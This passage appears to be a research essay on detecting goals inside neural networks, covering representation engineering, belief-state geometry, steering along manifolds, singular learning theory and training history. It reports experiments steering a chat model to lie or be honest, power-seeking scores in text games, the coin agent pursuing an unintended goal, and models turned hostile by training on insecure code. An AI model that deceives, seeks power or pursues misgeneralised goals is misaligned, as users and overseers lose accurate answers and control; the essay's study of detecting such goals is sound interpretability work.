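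Their method starts with a concept the researchers choose. To study honesty, they gave a chat model true statements with instructions to be honest or dishonest, recorded its activations, and fitted a direction that separated the two conditions. The direction distinguished honest from dishonest instructions in more than 90% of new examples. Adding it to the activations made the model tell the truth about the world's highest mountain when it would otherwise have lied, and subtracting it made an honest model lie.

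They also tried to make models more accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which models tend to repeat common human misconceptions. Asking the models to be more truthful didn't help. The strongest intervention raised the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model from 35.9% to 54.0%.

The experiment most relevant to goals used text-based games in which a player can gain power or act immorally. Adjusting the same model's representations to discourage both lowered its average power score over 30 games from 105.4 to 99.9 and its immorality score from 96.6 to 92.4, while its game reward rose slightly. The opposite adjustment left the power score almost unchanged, at 105.5. The method clearly affected something relevant to goals, but it did not control the model's power-seeking in both directions.

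An indicator for immorality also activated on the words "use the gun" in a harmless passage. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that the indicator may not track the model's intent, if it has any. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) suggest studying deception by asking separately how a model represents the true state of the world, how it represents an intention to deceive, and how the two combine to produce an answer. A single honesty direction could reflect either representation, or just the instruction to lie.

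Zou and colleagues described both neuroscientific views at Marr's algorithmic and implementational levels, and did not claim to have found a level he missed. In the Hopfieldian view, representational spaces are part of the algorithm, which the activity of whole populations implements. The paper's experiments took up the Hopfieldian interest in populations but mostly used single directions, as work on features does, and made little use of distances or shapes.

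### Distances without units

A dissimilarity matrix describes how activations are arranged without mentioning individual units. For a set of inputs, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the squared distance between the activation vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$:

$$D_{ij} = \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2.$$

Suppose network A has two units and maps three inputs to $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$. The squared distance is 2 between the first and second inputs, 2 between the second and third, and 4 between the first and third. Network B rotates these vectors by 45 degrees, to approximately $(0.71, 0.71)$, $(-0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, -0.71)$.

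Every unit now responds differently. The first unit outputs 1, 0 and −1 in network A, but 0.71, −0.71 and −0.71 in network B. No unit in network A matches any unit in network B. But the squared distances are still 2, 2 and 4, so the two networks have the same dissimilarity matrix.

A dissimilarity matrix has an advantage over a list of units because it can show when networks trained from different random starting points arrange inputs in the same way, even if they use their units differently. Representational geometry therefore easily meets McClamrock's demand that a higher-level description should capture generalisations.

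But behaviour also depends on how later layers read the activations, so networks A and B can behave differently despite having identical geometry. Suppose that the next layer of each uses the readout $(1,0)$, which keeps the first unit's output and ignores the second's. Network A then produces 1, 0 and −1, which separates all three inputs. Network B produces 0.71, −0.71 and −0.71, so it produces the same output for the second and third inputs.

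If we rotate the readout along with the activations, to $(0.71, 0.71)$, network B also produces 1, 0 and −1. The shared geometry therefore determines which linear readouts are possible, but not which one the network uses.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. An internal state can carry information in a format that later stages could easily use, yet have no effect on behaviour. It can also carry useful information in an awkward format. For example, the signals leaving the retina contain information about which object someone is looking at, but the brain has to process them much further before it can easily read off the object's identity.

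The distinction matters for the coin agent. In a hypothetical case, its activations separate game levels by the coin's position, but the part that chooses moves ignores this difference. A researcher who looked only at the distances between activations could wrongly conclude that the agent was trying to get the coin.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

The most precise predictions about geometry concern beliefs, where a belief is a probability distribution over the possible states of whatever produces the data.

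*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a source that prints a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, in an endless cycle. The source has three hidden states, one for each step of the cycle. An observer who sees only the output and joins at an unknown point has to infer which state the source is in.

If the observer has just seen "01", the 1 can't be the random bit, because a random bit always follows a fixed 1, so the next symbol must be random. If the observer has just seen "10", either symbol could be the random one, so the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1.

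| What the observer has seen | Belief: fixed 0 next, fixed 1 next, random bit next | Chance that the next symbol is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The prediction for the next symbol is the same in each row, but the beliefs and the predictions for the symbol after next differ. A network that kept only its next-symbol prediction would discard information it needs one step later.

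Sources like this are called hidden Markov models. For each symbol $x$, a matrix $T^{(x)}$ gives the probabilities of printing $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another. If an observer's belief is a row of probabilities $\eta$, the belief after seeing $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta T^{(x)}}{\eta T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

The top of the fraction combines the old belief with the new evidence, and the bottom makes the probabilities add up to 1.

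With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the belief after "10" lies halfway along one side. Distances in the triangle are meaningful because nearby beliefs lead to similar predictions about the entire future, as the derivation in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the output of hidden Markov models. One of these models had three hidden states, and the possible beliefs about which state it was in formed a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. They used linear regression to look for a matching plane in the network's 64-dimensional activations and found the fractal there.

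Regression in so many dimensions might find almost any shape, so the researchers fitted it to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. The fractal still appeared in the held-out data. When they shuffled the beliefs so that these no longer matched the inputs, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

Shai and colleagues' other main experiment gives stronger evidence than this picture that the network represents beliefs. In the process behind the picture, beliefs and next-symbol probabilities are linearly equivalent, so a linear method can't show which of them the network represents. In the other experiment, the source prints two random bits, followed by a third that depends on whether they match. Many of the 36 possible beliefs about this source give the same prediction for the next symbol.

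This geometry appeared in the activations of all the layers taken together, but not in the final layer alone. Distances between the network's representations corresponded closely to distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit) and much less closely to distances between next-symbol predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The network therefore represented distinctions that made no difference to its immediate prediction.

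### From toy transformers to large language models

These transformers were trained only on the output of one artificial source. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same structure in six open-weight language models already trained on ordinary data. Without training them further, the researchers gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from hidden Markov sources that used only two or three different letters. They had designed 30 of the 40 sources for the study, so the language models were unlikely to have encountered them before.

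A model had to identify the kind of source and then track its hidden state. Predictions improved rapidly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes fitted to the later activations were tested on held-out positions. In the best layer for each combination of model and source, their average fit to the correct beliefs ranged from 0.83 to 0.99.

The models' own predictions were less impressive. For one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, typical accuracy was about that of a simple predictor that remembers only the last four letters. A shortcut based on recent letters could explain such performance without any beliefs. But for most combinations of model and source, a readout trained on an intermediate layer predicted the next letter better than the model itself did. This suggests that the models carried information they didn't fully use, which is the gap between geometry and the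 models' own readout.

To test whether the models used the belief representations, Balcells and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that their probes had identified. The predictions stayed about as good when the replacement fitted the correct belief, but became much worse when it fitted an unrelated one. The geometry therefore contributes to the predictions, although some of the results were weaker or absent in the smallest model.

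*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that the earlier experiments still used artificial data, even though the models were not artificial. It adds that belief geometry, which concerns probabilities over the possible values of a hidden variable, is easy to confuse with concept geometry, which concerns how those values are arranged relative to one another. For example, a network might represent a story as equally likely to take place in spring or autumn, and separately represent the seasons as a circle.

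Finding belief geometry in ordinary text is harder because nobody knows the hidden states beforehand. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts among a model's features. It warns of a possible false positive, where a group of features forms such a shape only because each one covers a different part of some shared variable. In that case, the best single feature predicts as well as the whole shape, and the points in the middle don't represent uncertainty between the corners.

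A shape can also fit a concept's examples well without being specific to that concept. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple region of activation space to each of many concepts, and on average the region contained about 94% of new examples of its concept. But for most visual concepts, it contained almost as many examples of other things. Regions for individual words were more specific.

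### Why beliefs don't settle goals

These experiments show that a network can represent uncertainty about the process that produces its input and use this representation to predict what comes next. This gives "belief" a testable meaning inside a network, but it doesn't do the same for "goal".

The update rule contains observations and probabilities, but no preferences. Two agents with the same beliefs about where the coin is could still move differently, one towards the coin and the other to the wall. To distinguish them, a researcher would need to know how each agent turns beliefs into moves.

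For a language model, the hidden state behind a piece of text may include the writer's goal. A model processing a swindler's message could represent a high probability that the writer is trying to deceive someone, because this helps it predict the next sentence. A researcher could find and even change that representation, but it would be the model's belief about somebody else's goal. When the model is writing as an assistant, it is hard to say whether a similar state is a prediction about a character or part of what drives the model's own choices.

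*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the mathematics to systems that act as well as predict. The belief then depends on the history of both observations and actions. When several agents exchange information, each agent's belief is a component of the whole system's belief. This brings the theory closer to agents like the one in CoinRun, but it still describes only what agents must keep track of, and would need an addition to represent what they are trying to achieve.

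### Following a curve

Researchers usually try to change a network's behaviour by pushing its activations along a straight line. The geometry of the network's representations may also show when this is a mistake.

Suppose the three inputs to network A are short, medium and long objects, which it represents as the points $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$ on a half-circle. A researcher who wants to change "short" into "medium" might try moving the representation halfway towards "long". The halfway point is $(0,0)$, which is equally far from all three representations. A later unit that detects medium objects by reading the second coordinate would output 0 there, instead of the 1 it outputs for a real medium object.

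The researcher has to follow the curve to get from short to long through medium, because the curve turns and no single direction stays on it. Mathematicians call curves and smooth surfaces manifolds, and steering along a manifold means changing an activation while keeping it on the shape where the network's normal activations lie.

In the triangle of beliefs, by contrast, the midpoint between certainty that a fixed 0 comes next and certainty that a fixed 1 comes next is the belief that both are equally likely. An observer has this belief after seeing "10". The midpoint of a straight line is thus meaningful in belief geometry but not in concept geometry, which is a practical reason to keep the two separate.

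Even beliefs can lie on a curve if the network represents only a restricted family of them. If a model always predicts that numbers will cluster around some average, mixing a belief centred on 10 with one centred on 50 gives two separate peaks, not one peak at 30. Getting the model to predict numbers around 30 requires moving the peak.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that language models encode their predictions about number sequences as structured manifolds, and that effective steering has to respect the shape of these manifolds. The evidence comes from base models, which have not been further trained to act as assistants, and only from numerical tasks. It is often unclear what the continuous quantity would be in ordinary language, since concepts like loyalty and ambition lack the obvious order that lengths and averages have.

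A researcher looking for goals might therefore get a false negative. If pushing the activations in a straight line takes them to values the network never produces, a failure to change behaviour doesn't show that the representation is unimportant. A large effect would also be hard to interpret, because the push may have disrupted the network. Steering along the manifold reduces both problems, but someone has to identify the right manifold first, and changing a network's beliefs about numbers doesn't show that the same method can change its goals.

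### Large representations and important ones

Most methods for studying geometry give more weight to whatever varies most in the activations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues argue in *Representation biases* (2025) that this can be badly misleading.

The main example is a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about each input. The easy question depended on a simple sum of the inputs, and the hard one required a more complicated calculation. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the feature for the easy question accounted for over 50% of the variance and the feature for the hard one accounted for about 5%. The network's final step was equally simple for both, so a feature's share of the variance was a poor guide to how much the network relied on it.

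This can distort comparisons between networks. The network that answered both questions looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy question and very different from those that had learned only the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on the same hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks. Someone using similar geometry as evidence of similar computation would have grouped the networks incorrectly.

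A stronger version of the objection is that the same computation can have very different geometries. Suppose we add a third unit to network A that outputs 3 for the second input and 0 for the others, and the readout ignores it. The network still produces 1, 0 and −1. But the squared distances from the second input to the others rise from 2 to 11, while the squared distance between the first and third stays at 4, so the first and third inputs go from being the furthest apart to being the closest together.

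Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, mathematically analyze a broad class of weight changes that leave the function of a network with one hidden layer exactly the same. All of these changes amount to adding, duplicating or rescaling features in the activations. The more spare units a network has, the more its geometry can vary. They built networks that computed exactly the same function with nearly uncorrelated geometries, and others that computed different functions with very similar geometries.

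But Theiss and colleagues also found conditions under which choosing the network with the smallest weights leaves only one possible geometry, in which each feature counts according to its contribution to the output. The idle unit in the example would disappear, because removing it makes the weights smaller without changing the output.

Training often includes a penalty on large weights, but that may not be enough to bring real networks close to this ideal. Lampinen and colleagues found that the biases they describe generally persisted when they used such a penalty. Their networks were not all of the kind that Theiss and colleagues analysed, so the findings don't conflict, but researchers can't assume that ordinary training will make the most important features the most visible.

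The best reply is to intervene, because an intervention measures what a representation does even when it accounts for little of the variance. In the workspace experiments on Claude, for instance, small parts of the activation had large effects on the answers. Balcells and colleagues tested belief geometry in the same way, by swapping beliefs, and found that putting in the wrong belief damages the predictions while putting in the right one doesn't.

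Interventions can also rule out a misleading representation. Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction for utility, meaning how good or bad a situation is for the people in it. One standard statistical method produced the direction that was most accurate at picking the better of two situations, but strengthening or suppressing that direction hardly changed the model's behaviour. Subtracting the average activation for bad situations from the average for good ones produced a direction that did well on both tests.

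Lampinen and colleagues accept both tests, and the easy and hard features in their experiments pass them. They are concerned about an earlier step, because researchers have to find a candidate feature before they can intervene on it, and methods that favour large representations tend to find the easy ones.

This is a serious problem for anyone looking for goals. Suppose a network behaves well except under a complicated combination of conditions that was rare in training. Lampinen and colleagues found that networks tend to represent complex features and rare features more weakly. A map of the network's most prominent distances could then be accurate, and interventions could confirm that the network uses everything on it, but the map could still miss the exception because it lies in the small part of the representation that nobody examined.

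They traced part of the bias to the order of learning. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and whatever they learn first tends to take up more of the representation. When they trained a network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap between the two features narrowed. Two networks can therefore give the same answers but differ in geometry because they learned the same features in a different order.

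## The case for training history as a level

If the order of learning affects a network's geometry, it may be worth describing how the network learned as well as what it became. Poggio made a general version of this suggestion in 2012. He called it surprising that Marr's book gave no account of learning, and he added two levels above the computational one. From the top, his revised levels are evolution, learning and development, computation, algorithms, and hardware.

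Poggio's argument was partly practical. Engineers who know how to train a machine to recognise objects can build a working one without understanding the algorithm it ends up using. He thought one could therefore argue that a description of the learning algorithm and its built-in assumptions is "deeper and more useful" than a detailed description of what the system learns. Similarly, he placed evolution at a level above learning because anyone who knew how to evolve a learning system would not have to design one. He still thought that a full understanding needs every level.

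In the same paper, he dismissed deep learning networks as probably a distraction. They have since become the best illustration of his argument, because people routinely build them without knowing what algorithms training will produce. The coin agent also shows the argument's limits, since the experimenters knew exactly how they had trained it and still had to move the coin to find out where it would run.

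Poggio printed two colleagues' objections at the end of the paper. Keith Nishihara pointed out that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms. For an artificial network, the learning algorithm is usually some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Nishihara suggested drawing Marr's three levels twice, once for a module such as vision and once for the learning that produces it. On this view, learning can't be a level above Marr's three, because it is a separate process to analyse at all of them.

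Joel Leibo asked how the two new levels differ, since evolution looks like another learning algorithm. He also couldn't see how anyone could completely describe a complex system at a "learning" level, and thought that adding one would change what "level" means. His objection about completeness is a little weaker for artificial networks than for brains. The data, the code and the random starting point together determine a network's final weights, so a sufficiently detailed history is complete in the sense that someone could reproduce the network from it. But they would still have to examine the network to learn what it does.

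Poggio has kept the idea. *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio*, a page from CBMM, the research centre he directs, introduces a later interview with him and credits him with adding learning as a "crucial fourth level".

### Development as a separate question

Biologists can account for development without treating it as a level. In 1963, the biologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about any animal behaviour: what mechanism causes it, how it develops during the animal's life, what it contributes to survival, and how it evolved. A male chaffinch sings in spring because hormones act on its brain. It also sings the way it does because it heard adult chaffinches when it was young. Both explanations are correct, and neither is a coarser version of the other.

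For the coin agent, Tinbergen's question about mechanism is what in the weights makes it move to the right, and his question about development is how training put it there. Researchers can answer either question as coarsely or as finely as they like. This fits Nishihara's objection well, and it means training history could be essential to understanding a network even if Poggio was wrong to call it a level. Whether training history helps researchers find goal-relevant structure is a separate question.

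### From data to generalisation

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that it does. They start from the problem that several solutions can fit the training data equally well and still behave differently elsewhere, as the coin agent illustrates.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues propose a chain of steps by which training data determine how a network generalises to new inputs. Each possible setting of the network's weights can be thought of as a place on a map, with the network's loss (its error on the training data) as the height of the ground. The data determine the shape of this landscape. Training moves the network downhill, and the place it reaches determines its internal structure, which in turn determines how it generalises. They point out that most methods for making AI systems behave as intended work on the data or feedback, at the start of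 the chain, although the aim is to control generalisation, at the end.

Their mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed. In a singular model, many weight settings compute the same function. For example, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it often leaves the function unchanged. The weights can move in such directions without changing the loss, and some solutions have far more of this freedom than others.

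The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which never settles on one set of weights. It assigns a probability to every setting and updates these probabilities as data arrive. For a region of the map around a particular solution, the central approximation is

$$F = nL + \lambda \log n.$$

$n$ is the number of training samples, and $L$ is the solution's average loss per sample. The free energy, $F$, is minus the logarithm of the weight the learner gives the region, so a region with lower $F$ is more probable. All logarithms are natural.

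The remaining term, $\lambda$, is the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights around the solution. Suppose we accept any nearby weights whose loss is within some small margin of the solution's. If we halve the margin, the volume of acceptable weights shrinks by a factor of roughly $2^\lambda$, which is about a thousand for $\lambda = 10$ and about a billion for $\lambda = 30$. The theory counts a solution with low $\lambda$ as simple because its weights can be specified less precisely while the network still does nearly as well.

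### A simple solution and an accurate one

Suppose solution A has $L = 0.50$ and $\lambda = 10$, while solution B has $L = 0.49$ and $\lambda = 30$. B predicts slightly better, but it is much more complex.

| Samples | $F$ for A | $F$ for B | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 697 | A |
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,176 | A |
| 19,800 | 9,998.9 | 9,998.8 | almost equal |
| 100,000 | 50,115 | 49,345 | B |

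B's advantage in accuracy is $0.01n$, which grows in proportion to the data. Its penalty for complexity is $20 \log n$, which grows much more slowly. The two are equal at about 19,800 samples, and above that B is more probable. The change is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on $F$. At 19,000 samples, A is ahead by more than 1,000 to 1, and at 21,000, B is ahead by more than 50,000 to 1. (The approximation leaves out smaller terms, which could shift the crossing point.)

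If A and B were two goals that fit the training data, A simple and unintended and B intended, a learner could end up with A even though the data favoured B, because it hadn't seen enough samples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw this conclusion about simple misaligned solutions and complex aligned ones. If the examples that separate the goals became half as common, the gap in loss would shrink to about 0.005, and the learner would need about 42,600 samples to end up with B. This is only an illustration, since the numbers are invented and $\lambda$ isn't known for real goals.

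The problem is worse if no example separates the goals, as when the coin always lies at the end of the level. Then $L$ is the same for both goals, and the odds in favour of A are $n^{20}$. More data of the same kind would only increase the odds in favour of the unintended goal. Data that separates the goals helps, even in small amounts, which is consistent with the improvement Langosco and colleagues saw when they moved the coin in 2% of levels.

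### Stages in small networks

If ordinary training resembles this process, a network should move through distinct stages, usually from simpler solutions to more complex ones. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for such stages in two small transformers. They estimated $\lambda$ throughout training by randomly disturbing the weights and measuring how much the loss rose. They placed a stage boundary wherever the estimate levelled off.

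One of the transformers was a language model with about 3 million parameters (the numbers that training sets). It went through five stages:

| End of stage (training steps) | What the model acquired | Change in loss | Change in estimated $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | Predictions from the current word alone | −2.33 | +26.4 |
| 6,500 | Common short phrases and use of word position | −1.22 | +22.5 |
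| 8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous word | −0.18 | −1.57 |
| 17,000 | Induction heads | −0.40 | +8.62 |
| 50,000 | No significant change found | −0.34 | +1.77 |

Induction heads continue patterns from earlier in the text. If "Tomaso Poggio" has appeared once, they help the model predict "Poggio" the next time it reads "Tomaso". They depend on the previous-word heads. The components involved had begun to connect during the second stage, before the model's output visibly changed.

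The other transformer had about 50,000 parameters and learned to work out a hidden linear rule from examples in its input. For the first 1,000 steps, it learned to ignore the examples and guess close to zero. By step 40,000, it could infer the rule, and $\lambda$ had risen by another 149. The next stage, from step 40,000 to step 320,000, is more relevant to goals because the loss on typical data kept falling slightly while the model got worse at generalising to sequences with unusually large inputs. The estimated $\lambda$ fell by 56 over the same period, so the researchers could see that something was changing before they knew what to test.

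The fall in $\lambda$ is puzzling. A lower $\lambda$ at the same loss does reduce $F$, but Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that existing theories of how networks develop don't account for these stages. They also haven't shown that changes in $\lambda$ cause the changes in structure. They did find similar stages when they repeated the training from other random starting points.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland et al., 2024) applies the measurement to individual attention heads in the same kind of language model. It groups the heads by the shape of their $\lambda$ curves over training, and the groups match the jobs the heads do at the end. The paper reports that the method depended on following the curves over time, because the final values alone were less informative. A researcher who has checkpoints (copies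 of the weights saved during training) may therefore learn something about a component's job before working out its circuit.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the coin agent in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They extended the theory to reinforcement learning and trained a network to steer a mouse to cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In one run, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random place in the others. The network first moved the mouse up or left with equal probability. Later it steered the mouse toward the top-left region, passing through the cheese if that was on the way. Finally it steered the mouse straight to the cheese. At each transition, the shortfall from the best possible score dropped sharply and the estimated $\lambda$ rose.

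Stopping the training halfway would have produced a capable corner-seeking agent. The behaviour didn't last because this training, unlike the coin agent's, kept supplying examples in which going to the corner was a mistake.

### When an example matters

Data attribution methods try to identify which training examples are responsible for something a network does. They usually give each example a single score at the end of training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that one score can't be right if the network learns in stages, because the same example may help at one stage and do harm at another.

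They measure the influence of example $i$ on example $j$ by disturbing the weights at a checkpoint and recording the loss on both. If the two losses rise and fall together, giving more weight to $i$ should help the network with $j$. Near a transition between solutions $U$ and $V$, their calculation contains the term

$$\pi_U \pi_V (\mu_{i,U} - \mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U} - \mu_{j,V}),$$

where $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$ are the probabilities of the two solutions, and $\mu_{i,U}$ is the average loss on example $i$ under solution $U$. The product of the probabilities is 0.25 when the solutions are equally likely, but only about 0.01 when one of them has a probability of 99%. Influence should therefore peak during the transition, and it should peak most for the examples on which the solutions differ most.

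Lee and colleagues tested this first on a small two-layer network that learned the features of animals and plants. The network learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. The dog example helped it learn about sparrows while it was separating animals from plants, because both are animals, but hindered it while it was separating mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog example gave a similar pattern. They also removed examples for only short periods of training, and the removal had the largest effect when the predicted influence peaked.

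Similar changes appeared in Pythia, a family of publicly available language models. Influence between words in repeated patterns began to grow about 128 steps into training, strengthened for some 30,000 steps and then declined. Influence between paired marks, such as opening and closing brackets, was helpful very early in training and harmful later. In a small language model trained from scratch, giving repeated patterns extra weight sped up the formation of induction heads much more when done just as the heads began to form than when done earlier.

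Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, used a related measurement to choose training data. Their 15-million-parameter transformer learned to generate patterns of filled squares on a 16-by-16 grid, where each pattern had a connected path from bottom to top. The measurements suggested that the network would learn about paths faster from sparser patterns. When the researchers retrained it on data with more of these patterns, it did learn faster.

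None of these experiments concerned goals, but the formula suggests how data attribution could be applied to them. If $U$ and $V$ were two goals, the examples with the sharpest peaks would be the ones on which the goals disagree, and a researcher could use these to decide what to vary in a test. This would fail if the goals agreed on every training example, because $\mu_{i,U}$ would always equal $\mu_{i,V}$ and the term would be zero. Data attribution of this kind would therefore find nothing in game levels where the coin is always at the end, even though those levels are responsible for the problem.

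### From Bayesian learners to real training

Nobody trains large networks by Bayesian inference, because it would take far too much computation. Training normally uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the downhill direction from a small batch of examples, takes a step and repeats. It follows one path through the landscape without comparing the volumes of different regions. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes that there is little reason in advance to expect such a method to favour the solutions that count as simple under the theory.

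Stochastic gradient descent has some connections to Bayesian learning. The random choice of batches adds noise to each step, and this noise tends to move a network out of narrow basins more easily than broad ones. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out conditions under which the noisy steps approximate sampling from a Bayesian learner's probabilities. The steps and batches have to be small, and the noise has to vary slowly from place to place and be roughly the same in all directions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that Khan and Rue derived stochastic gradient descent and many related methods as approximations to a single Bayesian rule.

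Real training can also get stuck in a poor local minimum, a dip in the landscape that isn't the lowest. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that a Bayesian learner with any noise eventually escapes such a minimum, whereas gradient descent without noise may stay there permanently. The paper's theory agreed with its experiments partly because the researchers filtered out the training runs that got stuck. Those runs matter as much as the others to someone trying to find out what goal a particular network has.

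The evidence on timing is mixed. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested whether changes in free energy predict how long a network takes to move from one solution to another. He trained 500 small networks to do modular addition, and 168 of them went from memorising the training examples to answering new ones correctly. The relationship was in the expected direction but weak. In a second experiment with 60 even smaller networks, its direction depended on how he detected the transitions, so he called the result inconclusive.

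The definition of $\lambda$ assumes that the network is at a local minimum, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues trust estimates of $\lambda$ to rank attention heads correctly by complexity, but they don't guarantee the values.

The best argument for the theory is that its qualitative predictions keep proving useful. Pepin Lehalleur et al. cite an experiment by Carroll et al. in which transformers first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex one, as one would expect from the formula. (In that experiment, the simpler solution generalised and the more complex one memorised the training tasks, so the simpler solution isn't always the dangerous one.) But Elliott et al. and Lee et al. both describe the link between Bayesian learning and actual training as an open problem. Until someone solves it, the figure of 19,800 samples applies to an idealised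 learner, and we can't convert it into a number of training steps for a real one.

Other theories of training don't depend on the Bayesian comparison. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a "learning mechanics" to emerge that would relate to work on circuits as physics relates to biology. They point out that researchers can record every weight and update during training. But the theory they describe would mostly predict coarse averages, which could easily hide a goal that affects behaviour only in rare circumstances.

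### Two networks with identical weights

Suppose two networks have the same design and exactly the same weights. One learned them over millions of game levels, and the other got them from a random number generator that happened to produce the right numbers. Given the same input, both carry out the same arithmetic, so they behave identically. If $w$ stands for the weights, $h$ for the history, $x$ for an input and $y$ for the output, then

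$$p(y \mid x, w, h) = p(y \mid x, w).$$

Once someone knows the weights and can work out their consequences, the history adds nothing to the prediction.

The argument is sound, but it may seem to apply equally to features, circuits and distances between activations, which also add nothing for someone with complete knowledge of the weights and unlimited time to calculate. However, a researcher can derive all of these from the weights and a set of inputs, which makes them descriptions of the network. Nobody can derive the training history this way, because many histories could have led to the same weights. This supports Nishihara and Leibo. Training history is information about the process that made the network, so it doesn't sit between the weights and the goals as an intermediate level should.

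The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, depends on the weights and on the data that define the loss, but not on the route that training took. The two identical networks would therefore have the same $\lambda$ relative to the same data, even though only one of them was trained. The coefficient can also change with little change in behaviour. In the cheese experiment, the estimate fell slowly during the final stage of every run while the mouse's movements stayed almost the same.

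### History as a guide to the search

One reply to the identical-weights argument is that it depends on knowledge nobody has. Researchers can have all of a network's weights and still be unable to predict what it will do in circumstances they haven't thought of. They need a way to decide where to look, and training history can help.

Watching the coin agent in its training levels never changed the odds between the two goals, so the observer was left with the odds they started with. Singular learning theory gives a reason to start with odds that favour the simpler goal. This is difficult to apply because $\lambda$ is a property of a particular setting of the weights, not of a goal. A researcher would first have to train networks that reliably pursued each goal and compare their values of $\lambda$, and would then have to trust that real training favours simplicity in the way the theory describes.

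I think the stronger case for using training history is a more modest one. The training record shows which things always occurred together, and therefore what to separate in a test. That is how the experimenters knew to move the coin, an idea they would have reached much more slowly from the weights or the agent's successes.

This is harder for a language model, whose training data are far too large to read, though a computer can search them for specific patterns. Some effects of the data are also hard to predict by reading them. For example, training on insecure computer code made models hostile in unrelated conversations. In such cases, the researcher can change the history by retraining without the suspect examples or adding them at a different time, as Lee and colleagues did. Retraining is affordable for small networks, but for the largest models it would usually be too expensive to do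 more than a few times.

So training history can show what to change in order to tell two goals apart, which the existing schemes leave open. It is evidence about the network, just as a patient's medical history helps a doctor choose which tests to run, but the diagnosis still depends on the test results.

### What a part is for

The other reply concerns function rather than prediction. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Etiological theories of function explain the difference by history: hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, not because they made noise. The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed the best-known theory of this kind in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and applied it to beliefs and desires as well as to organs.

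The theory carries over to networks fairly naturally. Training strengthens some connections because of their effects on the loss or reward, so one can say that a circuit is for whatever effect explains why training strengthened it. This allows for malfunction. A diseased heart that can't pump is still for pumping, though one couldn't tell that from its present behaviour. Similarly, two identical networks could differ in what their parts are for if their training histories differed.

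The standard counterexample comes from Donald Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning kills Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, the molecules of a nearby dead tree that it also strikes rearrange into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson concluded that Swampman can't mean anything by its words, because it has never learned them. Millikan accepted a similar conclusion about accidental duplicates. Many other philosophers find this hard to believe, and think a theory must contain a mistake if it implies that Swampman's heart has no function or that Swampman has no beliefs.

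The network from the random number generator is a Swampman, and its lack of a training history doesn't make it any safer than the original. If the original would deceive its users in some situation, so would the copy. An engineer who refused to attribute a goal to the copy would need another word for whatever makes it behave that way. This is why the definition of goal-relevant structure leaves out origins.

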